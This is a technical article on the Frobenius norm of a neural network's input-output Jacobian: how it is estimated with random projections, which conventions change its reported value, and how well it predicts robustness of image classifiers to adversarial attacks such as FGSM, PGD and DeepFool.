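# The Frobenius norm of the input-output Jacobian as a measure of network stability and a predictor of adversarial vulnerability

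## The Jacobian norm and the robustness it is meant to predict

A neural network that classifies images takes in a list of pixel values and outputs one score for each class. Its input-output Jacobian at a given image is the matrix of partial derivatives of the scores with respect to the pixel values. Each entry is the rate at which one score changes as one pixel changes. The Frobenius norm of the matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, combines these rates into a single number. Researchers average this number over images not used in training and report the average as a measure of the network's stability. They often take a small value as a sign that the network is hard to fool with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image chosen to cause a mistake.

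Computing the average Jacobian norm requires no attacks or labels, which is much of its appeal. It is harder to tell whether the average predicts the effect of an attack.

### Outputs, derivatives and norms

The raw class scores go by the name of logits. Write x for the input and z for the vector of logits, with z_c the logit of class c. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

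$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{c'} e^{z_{c'}}}$$

Softmax preserves order, so the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability, and the network predicts that class. The logit margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest logit among the other classes. It is positive when the network is right and negative when it is wrong.

The Jacobian J has one row per class and one column per input value, with entries

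$$J_{c;i} = \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x_i}$$

For MNIST, a standard set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits in ten classes, J is a 10 by 784 matrix. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it is 10 by 3,072. Adding a sufficiently small perturbation ε to the image changes the logits by approximately Jε.

How far the outputs move depends on both the direction and the length of ε. Every matrix maps some set of perpendicular input directions to perpendicular output directions, and its singular values are the factors by which it stretches vectors along those input directions. The largest singular value is the spectral norm, the most that the matrix can stretch any unit vector. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values.

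Take a toy network with two pixels and two classes, and suppose that at some image

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The Frobenius norm is √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50, about 7.07. The spectral norm is the furthest that a perturbation of length one can move the logits, which here is √45, about 6.71. A perturbation of that length moves them this far if it raises both pixels equally, but only √5, about 2.24, if it raises one pixel and lowers the other by the same amount. These two distances are the singular values, and their squares, 45 and 5, add up to 50, the square of the Frobenius norm. In general, the Frobenius norm is at least as large as the spectral norm and at most √r times as large, where r is the matrix's rank. With ten classes the rank is at most ten, so the factor is at most about 3.2.

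The spectral norm therefore measures sensitivity in the worst direction, while the Frobenius norm measures something closer to sensitivity in a typical one. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) show that if independent Gaussian noise of small variance σ² is added to every pixel, the expected squared change in the outputs is about σ²‖J‖²_F. They call this average-case sensitivity. They differentiated the softmax probabilities, whereas Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, differentiated the logits, so the norms in the two papers cannot be compared directly. From here on, J means the Jacobian of the logits unless otherwise stated.

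### Adversarial examples and their size

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), and its meaning has hardly changed since. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) describes an adversarial example as a natural-looking input, made by a small, well-crafted perturbation of a real example, that causes the model to give the wrong output.

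Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would make a network assign an image to a chosen wrong class, and they found one for every image they tried. In an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units each, perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, reduced accuracy on the training digits to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors in the same network. This is a problem for any measure of average-case sensitivity, because a network can be almost unaffected by noise and still fail completely under smaller perturbations chosen to cause errors.

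To compare networks, researchers fix a perturbation budget, the largest change an attacker may make, measured in a chosen norm. An L2 budget limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, and an L-infinity budget limits the change to any single input value. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) motivated the L-infinity version by the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards everything finer than one grey level, 1/255 of the full range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to changes below that size. Small changes add up across an image, so shifting all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by one grey level gives a perturbation with an L2 length of about 0.22. Published experiments often use budgets much larger than one grey level. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues allowed 0.25, about 64 grey levels, on the grounds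 that each pixel there roughly means "ink" or "no ink" and that people still read the altered digits easily.

Two quantities summarise a network's robustness to attack. Robust accuracy is the share of test examples that the network still classifies correctly under a given attack and budget. Fooling distance is the size of the smallest perturbation an attack finds that changes the predicted class of a single image. For an attack that minimises perturbation size, the two give much the same information, because a correctly classified image stays correctly classified when its fooling distance is larger than the budget.

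### How the attacks work

Suppose the toy network's logits are 2 and 1 and the first class is correct, so the logit margin is 1. The gradient of the margin is the first row of J minus the second, which is (−1, −5). Raising the first pixel therefore lowers the margin at a rate of 1, and raising the second lowers it at a rate of 5.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes the gradient of the training loss with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every pixel by the full budget in that direction:

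$$\epsilon = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L})$$

In the toy case, the attack raises both pixels, the margin falls by six times the budget, and the prediction flips once the budget passes 1/6. For a linear network with two classes, no other L-infinity attack does better. Deep networks are not linear, so projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small FGSM steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and bringing the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside. Hoffman and colleagues, for example, used steps of one grey level and a limit of 32 grey levels on MNIST.

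DeepFool looks for a short L2 perturbation. It treats the network as linear around the current image, works out the distance to the boundary with each rival class, steps to the nearest boundary, and repeats until the prediction changes. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018), in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*, give the distance it uses for two classes 1 and 2:

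$$d = \frac{|z_1 - z_2|}{\|\nabla_x z_1 - \nabla_x z_2\|_2}$$

For the toy network, the L2 distance to the boundary is 1/√26, or 0.196. The smallest FGSM perturbation that flips the same prediction has an L2 length of 0.236, so using FGSM to estimate the distance overestimates it by about a fifth, even with no curvature.

The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises a weighted sum of the perturbation's size and a penalty that is positive while the correct class has the largest logit. A binary search over the relative weight finds a small perturbation that still causes a misclassification. Because the penalty uses logits, the attack works even when the softmax probabilities are so close to 0 and 1 that their gradients nearly vanish.

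Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps each one only if the network's output scores move closer to a mistake. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks: Square Attack, two versions of PGD that tune their own step sizes, and an attack that minimises the perturbation's length. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

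Researchers use several attacks because one failed attack proves very little. A perturbation that fools the network may exist within the budget even if the attack missed it, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure. Measured fooling distance is likewise an upper bound on the true distance to the boundary, and weaker attacks give looser bounds. When Hoffman and colleagues ran several attacks on the same networks, Carlini-Wagner was the most effective, followed by PGD, FGSM and random noise. They warn that FGSM and PGD can misrepresent where the closest boundary lies. Even their strongest attack, whose settings they had not tuned carefully, failed on some CIFAR-10 images.

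They also found a case of gradient masking, in which a network has small or uninformative gradients at the data points but is still easily fooled by nearby inputs. The network was trained with defensive distillation, which divides the logits by a number called the "temperature" before softmax during training. A network trained at temperature 100 looked robust when they attacked it with FGSM and PGD at temperature 1, but was fragile when they attacked it at 100.

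### Training methods

Four training methods recur in the comparisons. Weight decay, also called L2 regularisation, adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights to the training loss and so favours small weights. Dropout switches off a random share of the units, often half, at each training step, so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Both are used to reduce overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues listed dropout among the generic strategies that do not significantly reduce vulnerability to adversarial examples.

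Adversarial training trains the network on inputs that an attack has perturbed, paired with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM images. The error of an MNIST network on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. FGSM is a weak attack, so the second figure would probably be higher under a stronger one.

Jacobian regularisation adds the squared Frobenius norm itself to the loss. In the form that Hoffman and colleagues use, the network minimises

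$$\mathcal{L} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B}\|J(x)\|_F^2$$

where B is the current batch of training images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. For a linear model J is simply the weight matrix, and the penalty reduces to weight decay. In a deep network the two come apart, because the Jacobian also depends on which units are active at the image in question.

### How the measure arose

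Penalties on input derivatives are more than twenty years older than the literature on adversarial examples in deep networks. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition* (1991), Drucker and Le Cun proposed "double backpropagation", which adds a term that depends on the Jacobian to the usual training objective. They returned to the method in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (1992). They wanted to improve accuracy on new characters, and reasoned that a small change to an input pattern should not change the output. According to Hoffman and colleagues, the added term was the squared gradient of the loss, which is a single vector, and penalties on the full matrix of output derivatives came later.

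Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, penalised the squared Frobenius norm of the whole Jacobian of an encoder, the half of an autoencoder that turns an input into a hidden representation. The other half, the decoder, reconstructs the input from that representation. It shared the encoder's weights, so the network could not lower the penalty simply by shrinking every hidden value and having the decoder scale it back up. After training six kinds of feature extractor on MNIST, the researchers also averaged each one's norm over validation images and reported that it "strongly correlates" with the error of the classifier they later built on top, measured without any adversarial attack. The contractive autoencoder had the smallest norm and the lowest error (1.14%) and the plain autoencoder the largest norm and the highest error (1.78%), but one pair in between was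 out of order.

*Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Gu and Rigazio, 2014) introduced the link between the Jacobian norm and adversarial attacks. Gu and Rigazio regarded adversarial examples as unavoidable, since enough added noise will make any model misclassify, so they aimed to increase the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Ideally they would have penalised the Frobenius norm of the full input-output Jacobian, but they judged that this took too much computation and penalised the norm of each layer's Jacobian instead. On one MNIST network, the attack still succeeded on every image, but the average distortion it needed rose from 0.084 to 0.107. The error on clean digits also rose, from 1.8% to 2.3%.

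*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes this as perhaps one of the earliest defences. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) points out that many stronger attacks have appeared since Gu and Rigazio tested it. Their experiment therefore gives only modest support for the layer-wise penalty, and it did not test the full Jacobian.

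Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues penalised the full Jacobian in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016), which sought to explain why deep networks do well on new data. Their theory called for a small spectral norm near the training images. Differentiating the spectral norm requires a singular value decomposition, which is slow, so they penalised the Frobenius norm, an upper bound on it. They reported higher accuracy on clean images. With only 1,000 training digits, a convolutional network reached 96% on MNIST, against 94% with weight decay. Jakubovitz and Giryes then used the same penalty to defend against adversarial attacks, applying it in a second phase of training after the network had reached high accuracy.

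Hoffman and colleagues reduced the computation needed for the penalty enough to make it practical for general use, and tested it against noise, PGD and Carlini-Wagner attacks. They also reported the norm on test images for networks trained with different regularisers, and their discussion of CIFAR-10 refers to "the order of stability measured by" that norm. By this point the norm was used both as a term to minimise in training and as a score for trained networks.

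### Two claims

One claim is that intervening to lower the norm makes a network more robust. The other is that, of two trained networks, the one with the smaller norm measured on held-out data is more robust. The two claims are easy to conflate. Hoffman and colleagues do this when they infer from their regularised MNIST network's much smaller norm and unchanged clean accuracy that the margins around its predictions have grown. They then attacked the network, so the first claim does not depend on that inference. The second claim does depend on it whenever someone reports the norm instead of attacking the network.

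The first claim could be true even if the second is false. During Jacobian regularisation, the ordinary loss pushes the logit margin up while the penalty pushes the derivatives down, and DeepFool's distance depends on both. Two networks trained by different methods may differ in both margin and derivatives, but the norm measures only the derivatives.

The Jacobian norm also measures sensitivity only at the inputs where it is evaluated. Jakubovitz and Giryes averaged the norm for MNIST networks with several defences. On clean images it was 0.14 after ordinary training and 0.141 after adversarial training, so the two networks would appear equally stable by the usual score. On images perturbed by DeepFool, the averages were 0.188 and 0.143 respectively. Goodfellow and colleagues had found, with a different MNIST network, that adversarial training removed four fifths of the errors under FGSM.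 If it had even a fraction of that effect here, the clean-data norm did not reflect it. Jacobian regularisation did lower the clean-data norm, to 0.0315, as expected of a method that penalises this norm directly.

The two claims need different experiments. The first can be tested by training the same architecture with and without the penalty and running a strong attack on both versions. Testing the second requires many networks trained by many methods, ranked by norm and then compared with an independent ranking by robust accuracy or fooling distance. Novak and colleagues came closest to that scale, with thousands of networks, but they compared the norm with accuracy on ordinary test images and did not attack any of the networks.

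## Estimating the norm on held-out data

Two groups that measure the Jacobian norm of the same network can report values that differ several-fold. Most of the difference comes from the choice of outputs, the kind of average and the units of the pixel values. Random sampling accounts for little of it because it is easy to control.

### One backward pass per class

Automatic differentiation software can find the derivative of a single number with respect to every input value in one backward pass through the network. Take as that number a weighted sum of the logits, v·z, where v is a fixed vector with one entry per class. The backward pass then returns vᵀJ, the same weighted sum of the rows of J. If v has a 1 for class c and 0 everywhere else, the result is row c. One pass for each of the C classes gives the exact squared norm:

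$$\|J\|_F^2 = \sum_{c=1}^{C}\left\|\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x}\right\|_2^2$$

The toy network from the previous section has a Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), so the two passes contribute 9 and 41, which add up to 50.

Sokolić and colleagues penalised the full Jacobian in this way, which takes computation proportional to the number of classes. Measuring a trained ten-class network takes little computation compared with training it. A test set of 10,000 images needs 100,000 single-image backward passes, while the MNIST training runs of Hoffman and colleagues took 15 million (150,000 steps on batches of 100 images). The example script in Facebook's *jacobian_regularizer*, the PyTorch code released with their paper, uses the exact method when it evaluates a network on the test set.

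Using the norm as a training penalty is harder than estimating it on held-out data. The penalty changes at every step, and updating the weights requires its gradient, which means differentiating a second time through each backward pass. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, computing the penalty exactly would take 1,000 backward passes per step.

### One random direction

Hoffman and colleagues replace the C passes with a single pass in a random direction:

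1. Draw C independent standard normal numbers and divide the resulting vector by its length. This gives a unit vector v that is equally likely to point in any direction of the output space.
2. Compute the weighted sum of logits v·z.
3. Backpropagate it to the input, which gives vᵀJ.
4. Square the length of vᵀJ and multiply by C.

In the toy network, v = (1, 1)/√2 gives vᵀJ = (7, 5)/√2, with squared length 37, so the estimate is 74. The perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2 gives an estimate of 26. Both are far from the true value of 50, but their average is exactly 50, as it is for any pair of perpendicular directions.

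The estimator is unbiased for any Jacobian. Write the squared length as a double sum over classes:

$$\|v^\top J\|_2^2 = v^\top JJ^\top v = \sum_{a,b} v_a v_b\,(JJ^\top)_{ab}$$

Flipping the sign of one entry of v gives an equally likely vector, so the product of two different entries averages to zero. The squared entries add up to 1 and all have the same average, which must therefore be 1/C. Only the diagonal terms survive:

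$$\mathbb{E}\,\|v^\top J\|_2^2 = \frac{1}{C}\sum_a (JJ^\top)_{aa} = \frac{1}{C}\|J\|_F^2$$

Multiplying by C recovers the squared norm.

The paper's formula for averaging several projections omits this factor C, although the preceding equation and the pseudocode both include it. Using the printed formula with unit vectors gives a squared norm that is too small by a factor of C. With ten classes, the norm itself is too small by a factor of about 3.2. According to a comment in Facebook's code, the random vectors have length √C, which would make the printed formula correct and may explain the omission. However, the function returns unit vectors, and a later line multiplies by C. The MATLAB example *Train Robust Deep Learning Network with Jacobian Regularization*, from MathWorks, uses both versions correctly. Its formula needs no correction because it uses unnormalised Gaussian vectors, whose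 squared length averages C, while its code normalises the vectors and multiplies by the number of classes.

The squared Frobenius norm is the trace of JJᵀ, the sum of its diagonal entries, so it can be estimated with the random-vector methods that Girard (1987) and Hutchinson (1989) used for traces. Hoffman and colleagues analyzed the projection's error and tested it against attacks, and they acknowledge that Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori had already used the same projection for Jacobian penalties in 2017.

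One backward pass can compute vᵀJ for every image in a batch. The code draws a separate v for each image, adds up the weighted sums v·z, and differentiates the total with respect to all the pixels. Since each image's logits normally depend only on that image's pixels, the gradient with respect to those pixels is that image's vᵀJ.

### How noisy one projection is

Let s₁, …, s_C be the singular values of J, counting zeros, and let u_k be the component of v along the output direction that belongs to s_k. The estimate is then

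$$C\sum_{k=1}^{C} s_k^2 u_k^2$$

If all the singular values are equal, the sum is s² times the squared length of v, which is always 1. Every direction gives the right answer and the variance is zero. If only one singular value is nonzero, the estimate depends entirely on how far v happens to point along one direction. The general formula, which Hoffman and colleagues derive by averaging over random rotations, is

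$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{2C}{C+2}\sum_k s_k^4 - \frac{2}{C+2}\Big(\sum_k s_k^2\Big)^2$$

For a given Frobenius norm, the sum of fourth powers is largest when one singular value carries everything. Dividing by the square of the true value then gives the bound

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}}{\|J\|_F^4} \le \frac{2(C-1)}{C+2}$$

The bound is 1.5 for ten classes and stays below 2 for any number of classes, whatever the architecture or data. In the toy network, the squared singular values are 45 and 5, so the variance is 2,050 − 1,250 = 800. The standard deviation is therefore about 28, which is 57% of the true value of 50.

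The variance of the estimate comes closer to the worst case when a few singular values dominate the Jacobian. One measure of this is the stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm, which is 1 for a rank-one matrix and C when all C singular values are equal. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues, 2025) reports a stable rank of 32 for a wide residual network trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. This limits the relative variance of one projection to 0.042, so the standard deviation is at most about 20% of the squared norm, compared with 139% under the general bound for 100 classes. Hoffman and colleagues had speculated that networks with many classes might have extra structure of this kind.

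Theory also gives a reason to expect the opposite in some networks. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) proves that, when the norms of the Jacobian and the offset are limited at each training point, the classifier with the lowest training loss has rank-one Jacobians at those points. The proof assumes that the training data are sparse, meaning that a classifier of this kind can change its loss on one example without affecting the others. To the extent that a Jacobian penalty pushes a network towards this solution, it also makes the random-projection estimate noisier. For a ten-class network it is safest to assume the full 1.5.

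### From one image to a test set

For a single image, a relative variance of 1.5 means that the estimate's standard deviation is 122% of the true squared norm. If a ten-class Jacobian has rank one, the estimate falls below half the true value about half the time, and it can be as much as ten times the true value. A single projection is therefore too noisy to determine which of two images has the larger norm.

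Averaging over a test set removes most of this error. Suppose the Jacobian has the same squared norm at each of 10,000 images, and each image gets its own random vector. The relative standard error of the average is then at most √(1.5/10,000), or 1.2%. Taking the square root halves a small relative error, so the relative standard error of the norm is at most about 0.6%.

In practice the norm varies between images. Let κ be the standard deviation of the squared norm across images, divided by its mean. With N images and one projection each, the average has two separate sources of error:

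$$\text{estimator noise} \le \sqrt{\frac{1.5\,(1+\kappa^2)}{N}}, \qquad \text{image sampling} = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt N}$$

The estimator noise grows with κ because images with large norms contribute large errors. The sampling term arises because the test images are only a sample of the images the network might have to classify. For κ = 1 and N = 10,000, the two errors are 1.7% and 1.0%, which combine in quadrature to 2.0%. More projections per image reduce the estimator noise, and the exact method removes it, but only more images reduce the sampling term. A few images with extreme norms increase κ and both errors, so the spread of the norms is worth reporting alongside the average.

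Retraining the same network changes the norm more than either of these. For an unregularised MNIST network, Hoffman and colleagues report a test-set norm of 32.9, with a 95% confidence interval of ±3.3 over five training runs. That is an uncertainty of 10%, so a projection error of about 1% hardly matters when comparing training methods.

Taking the square root separately for each image is a common mistake that biases the result, and averaging over more images does not remove the bias. The estimate is unbiased for the squared norm, but the square root of a noisy estimate is too small on average. With ten classes, rank-one Jacobians and one projection per image, the average of these square roots is 18% below the true mean norm. There is no bias if the singular values are all equal, so the mistake can also change the order of two networks whose singular values are distributed differently. Averaging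 the squared estimates before taking a single square root avoids this bias, as does using the exact method.

### Projections during training

Training can use noisier estimates than measurement because each step draws new random vectors, so the errors average out over many steps. With batches of 100 images and one projection per image, the bound gives a relative error of about 12% in the batch's penalty if the Jacobian norms are similar across images.

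Hoffman and colleagues compared the exact penalty with estimates from one and three projections by training a small convolutional network on MNIST with each. They ran each version five times with λ = 0.01 and tracked accuracy and the Jacobian norm on the test set throughout training. The three sets of curves were almost indistinguishable. Because the experiment compares trained networks, it does not show that one projection accurately estimates the Jacobian norm at a single image. It also covers only one architecture and ten classes, though the variance bound gives some reason to expect similar results elsewhere.

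With one projection, training the MNIST network took about 1.3 times as long as ordinary training. The largest reported increase was a factor of about 2, for ResNet-18, a deeper network, on CIFAR-10. The saving over the exact method is described as "orders of magnitude", but with ten classes the penalty needs only a tenth as many backward passes. The phrase fits ImageNet better, because its thousand classes mean a thousandfold reduction in backward passes.

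In the Facebook code, the user sets the number of projections, and −1 selects the exact method. Setting it to 10 for a ten-class network takes as much computation but gives only an estimate, because ten independent random vectors overlap. The standard deviation for a single image can reach 39%, whereas it would be zero with ten perpendicular vectors.

### Other random vectors and newer estimators

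Any random vector whose entries are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance one, can replace the unit vector and gives an unbiased estimate without the factor C. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* (2026) states that standard normal vectors are the usual choice and that vectors of random +1s and −1s give the smallest variance. *Inverse-Free Wilson Loops for Transformers* (2025) also uses random signs, and bounds the probability of exceeding a fixed relative error by a quantity that falls exponentially with the number of vectors.

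For the toy Jacobian, the standard deviation is 64 with normal vectors, 28 with unit vectors and 24 with random signs. It is largest with normal vectors because their length varies as well as their direction. Random signs give the smallest variance among vectors with independent entries, but the entries of a unit vector are not independent, so unit vectors can give a smaller one. For example, for a rank-one Jacobian that moves all ten logits by equal amounts, the relative variance is 1.8 with random signs and 1.5 with unit vectors.

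The random vector can also come from the input space. *Jacobian Regularization Stabilizes Long-Term Integration of Neural Differential Equations* multiplies the Jacobian by a random input vector. The product is the outputs' rate of change in that direction, which forward-mode differentiation can compute. For an image classifier, unit vectors always give a noisier estimate in the input space than in the output space, because there are many more pixels than classes. On MNIST, if the Jacobian's ten singular values were equal, the relative variance would be about 0.2 with input vectors and zero with output vectors.

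Walker and colleagues describe a related method that needs no derivatives. It adds Gaussian noise to the input, averages the squared change in the outputs and divides by the noise variance. This estimate approaches the squared norm as the noise shrinks, which follows from Novak and colleagues' result on noise. The method works on a network that can only be run forwards, but with noise of any practical size it measures the average response over a region around the image, which may differ from the derivative at the image itself.

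*Hutch#* (Chen, Halikias and colleagues, 2026) combines Jacobian products with r random vectors in the input space and r in the output space, and subtracts a correction built from both sets. Its error falls as 1/r, compared with 1/√r for plain averaging. On synthetic 1,000 by 1,000 matrices, it was far more accurate than plain averaging when a few singular values dominated, but sometimes less accurate when the singular values were nearly equal.

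This improvement helps little with networks that have few classes. For a ten-class network with r = 5, the method uses ten products, as many as the exact computation, and its estimate can still have a relative standard deviation of 40%. For the CIFAR-100 network with stable rank 32, the variance formulas imply that the method would need at least 132 products to be more accurate than plain averaging with normal vectors, while the exact norm takes 100. It could help for a network with 1,000 or more classes whose Jacobian has only a few large singular values.

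Other matrix norms take more computation to estimate than the Frobenius norm. In the training comparison of Tsyganov and colleagues, each product with the Jacobian took roughly as long as a backward pass. The Frobenius penalty used one product. The spectral penalty used three in sequence, because each step of the usual method for finding the largest singular value starts from the previous step's result. Tsyganov and colleagues proposed a penalty on the logits' sensitivity to the pixel that affects them most, measured by the length of the change in the logit vector per unit change in that pixel. This penalty used five products, four of which can run in parallel.

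The method uses random signs to estimate the sensitivity of every pixel at once, then computes the sensitivity of the pixel with the largest estimate exactly. Its answer is therefore correct whenever it picks the right pixel. An older iterative method can get stuck on a wrong answer. For the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, it settles on 1 instead of 2 with a probability of at least 29.5%, and further iterations do not correct it. The random-projection estimate of the Frobenius norm cannot get stuck in this way, which is an advantage for a quantity meant to be reported routinely.

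### What a reported norm refers to

Published figures and code differ in what they differentiate and how they average:

| Source | Outputs | Quantity | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | Logits | Norm, with the kind of average unstated | Test set |
| Facebook | Logits | Half the mean squared norm | Test set, in the example script |
| Novak and colleagues | Probabilities | Mean norm | Test set |
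| MathWorks | Probabilities | Mean squared norm, as a penalty | Training batches |

The choice between logits and probabilities matters most, because no constant factor converts one norm into the other. Softmax reduces the outputs' sensitivity to the input by an amount that depends on the network's confidence at each image. The random-projection method works for both but tends to be noisier for probabilities, since the probability Jacobian has nearly rank one when the network splits almost all the probability between two classes.

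The choice of average matters when a few images are much more sensitive than the rest. If nine images have a norm of 1 and a tenth has a norm of 20, the mean norm is 2.9 and the root mean square is 6.4. Jacobian regularisation penalises the mean squared norm, which depends mainly on the extreme images. The ranking of two networks can therefore depend on which average is used. The exact method gives both averages from the same backward passes, so there is little reason to report only one for a ten-class network.

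The images should come from outside the training set. Novak and colleagues found that an MNIST network was much less sensitive close to its training images than elsewhere in the input space. A training-set average would therefore understate sensitivity to new images, especially for networks trained with Jacobian regularisation, which lowers the norm at the training images.

Dropout should be off during measurement. With dropout on, the software computes the Jacobian of a randomly thinned network, scaled up to compensate for the missing units. In a linear network, the average of these thinned Jacobians is the full Jacobian, so their average squared norm exceeds the full network's by a variance term. Facebook's example script never switches the network to evaluation mode. This is harmless there because the network has no dropout or batch normalisation, but it would distort the result if the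 script were reused for a network with either.

In training mode, batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using the mean and variance of the current batch, so each image's outputs depend on every other image in the batch. The gradient of the batch total no longer separates into one Jacobian per image, and the estimate includes derivatives of one image's outputs with respect to another image's pixels. In evaluation mode, the layer uses fixed averages from training, which avoids the problem. The MathWorks example computes its penalty in training mode on a network with three batch normalisation layers, so the quantity it minimises is not quite the Jacobian norm of the network it later tests.

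### The units of the input

Most image classifiers receive pixel values that someone has already shifted and rescaled. For MNIST, Hoffman and colleagues start from values between 0 and 1, subtract the mean of 0.1307 and divide by 0.3081, which they call the variance but which is the standard deviation. Write x for the original pixel values and x′ for the preprocessed ones. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{0.3081}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x'} \approx 3.25\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x'}$$

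Every entry of the Jacobian grows by the same factor, so the norm per raw pixel unit is 3.25 times the norm per preprocessed unit. The CIFAR-10 preprocessing subtracts 0.5 and multiplies by 2, giving a range from −1 to 1, so the factor is 2. The shift does not affect the norm in either case. The ImageNet preprocessing divides the red, green and blue values by 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225, so each channel needs its own factor, between 4.37 and 4.46.

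The paper does not state the unit of its norms. The released code differentiates with respect to the preprocessed input tensor, so the published figures are almost certainly per unit of preprocessed input. For networks trained with the Jacobian penalty alone, the paper reports norms of 1.1 on MNIST and 4.0 on CIFAR-10. In raw pixel units, these become about 3.6 and 8.0, so the CIFAR-10 norm falls from 3.6 times the MNIST norm to 2.2 times. The choice of unit does not affect comparisons between networks with the same preprocessing.

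The example output in Facebook's documentation shows how much the conventions can together affect the reported value. After five epochs of training on MNIST, the script prints a "Jacobian loss" of 0.977. This is half a mean squared norm, so the corresponding norm is √(2 × 0.977), or 1.40, per preprocessed unit, and 4.5 per raw pixel unit. The printed loss covers only the last mini-batch of 16 images, because the script computes the average over all 10,000 test images but does not return it.

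Units also affect the strength of the penalty. Hoffman and colleagues kept λ = 0.01 when they moved from MNIST to CIFAR-10, without further tuning. Because the penalty uses the squared norm, the conversion factors are squared too, and the same λ penalizes the Jacobian per raw pixel unit about 2.6 times more strongly on CIFAR-10.

Mixing units matters most when the norm is compared with the size of an attack. Hoffman and colleagues measure fooling distance on the original pixel scale from 0 to 1, but their Jacobian norms appear to be computed with respect to preprocessed pixels. If an MNIST network has a logit margin of 10, and the gradient of that margin has length 5 per preprocessed unit, the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary is 2 preprocessed units, which is only 0.62 on the original scale.

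## Why a small Jacobian should mean a robust classifier

The argument for the Jacobian norm replaces the network near an image x with a linear function:

$$z(x+\epsilon) \approx z(x) + J(x)\,\epsilon$$

The rest of the argument uses a linear approximation of the network around x, so its conclusions hold only for perturbations small enough that J barely changes between x and x + ε. Many published perturbation budgets are larger than that. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 throughout, and norms of J are per unit on that scale.

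### Random noise and the worst direction

Suppose that noise adds an independent random amount to each pixel, with mean zero and variance σ². Logit c then changes by the sum of J_{c;i}ε_i over all pixels i. In the average of the square of this sum, the products of noise at different pixels vanish, which leaves σ² times the sum of J²_{c;i}. Adding up the classes gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\epsilon\|_2^2 = \sigma^2\,\|J\|_F^2$$

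This result is why Novak and colleagues use the norm to measure average-case sensitivity. The toy Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has a squared norm of 50, so noise with σ = 0.01 moves the logits by a root-mean-square distance of 0.071.

With d pixel values, the noise vector has a typical length of σ√d, so noise moves the logits by only about ‖J‖_F/√d per unit length. A perturbation in the worst direction moves them by the spectral norm, ‖J‖₂, per unit length. The Frobenius norm is at most √r times the spectral norm, where r is the rank of J, because its square is the sum of r squared singular values, each at most ‖J‖₂². For ten classes, √r is at most 3.2, so on MNIST, where √d is 28, a perturbation in the worst direction moves the logits between 9 and 28 times as far as noise of the same length. On CIFAR-10, the range is 18 to 55.

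The Frobenius norm is an upper bound on the spectral norm and can therefore replace it in a training penalty, but it is less reliable for ranking networks. Suppose network A has ten singular values of 3.16 and network B has a single nonzero one of 4. Their Frobenius norms are 10 and 4, so B looks 2.5 times as stable, yet B is more sensitive to a perturbation in the worst direction (4 versus 3.16). The two norms are guaranteed to give the same ranking only when the Frobenius norms differ by a factor of more than √r, where r is the maximum rank of the Jacobian.

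The two norms may agree much more closely than this when the networks are similar. Tsyganov and colleagues measured the stable rank, which is the squared ratio of the Frobenius norm to the spectral norm, for networks trained on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. It was 30.9 without a penalty and between 27.8 and 28.8 with penalties on three different matrix norms. The Frobenius norm was therefore 5.3 to 5.6 times the spectral norm, and using one in place of the other would change a comparison between these networks by about 5%. The networks shared an architecture and a dataset, and the ratio could vary more between architectures.

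### The distance to the decision boundary

DeepFool's formula for the distance to a decision boundary follows from the same linear approximation. Let y be the correct class, which the network predicts, and let c be a rival. Write J_y and J_c for their rows of the Jacobian. A perturbation ε changes the gap z_y − z_c by (J_y − J_c)·ε. The gap closes fastest when ε points directly against J_y − J_c, and it then shrinks by ‖J_y − J_c‖₂ per unit of length. The L2 distance to the boundary with class c is therefore

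$$D_c = \frac{z_y - z_c}{\|J_y - J_c\|_2}$$

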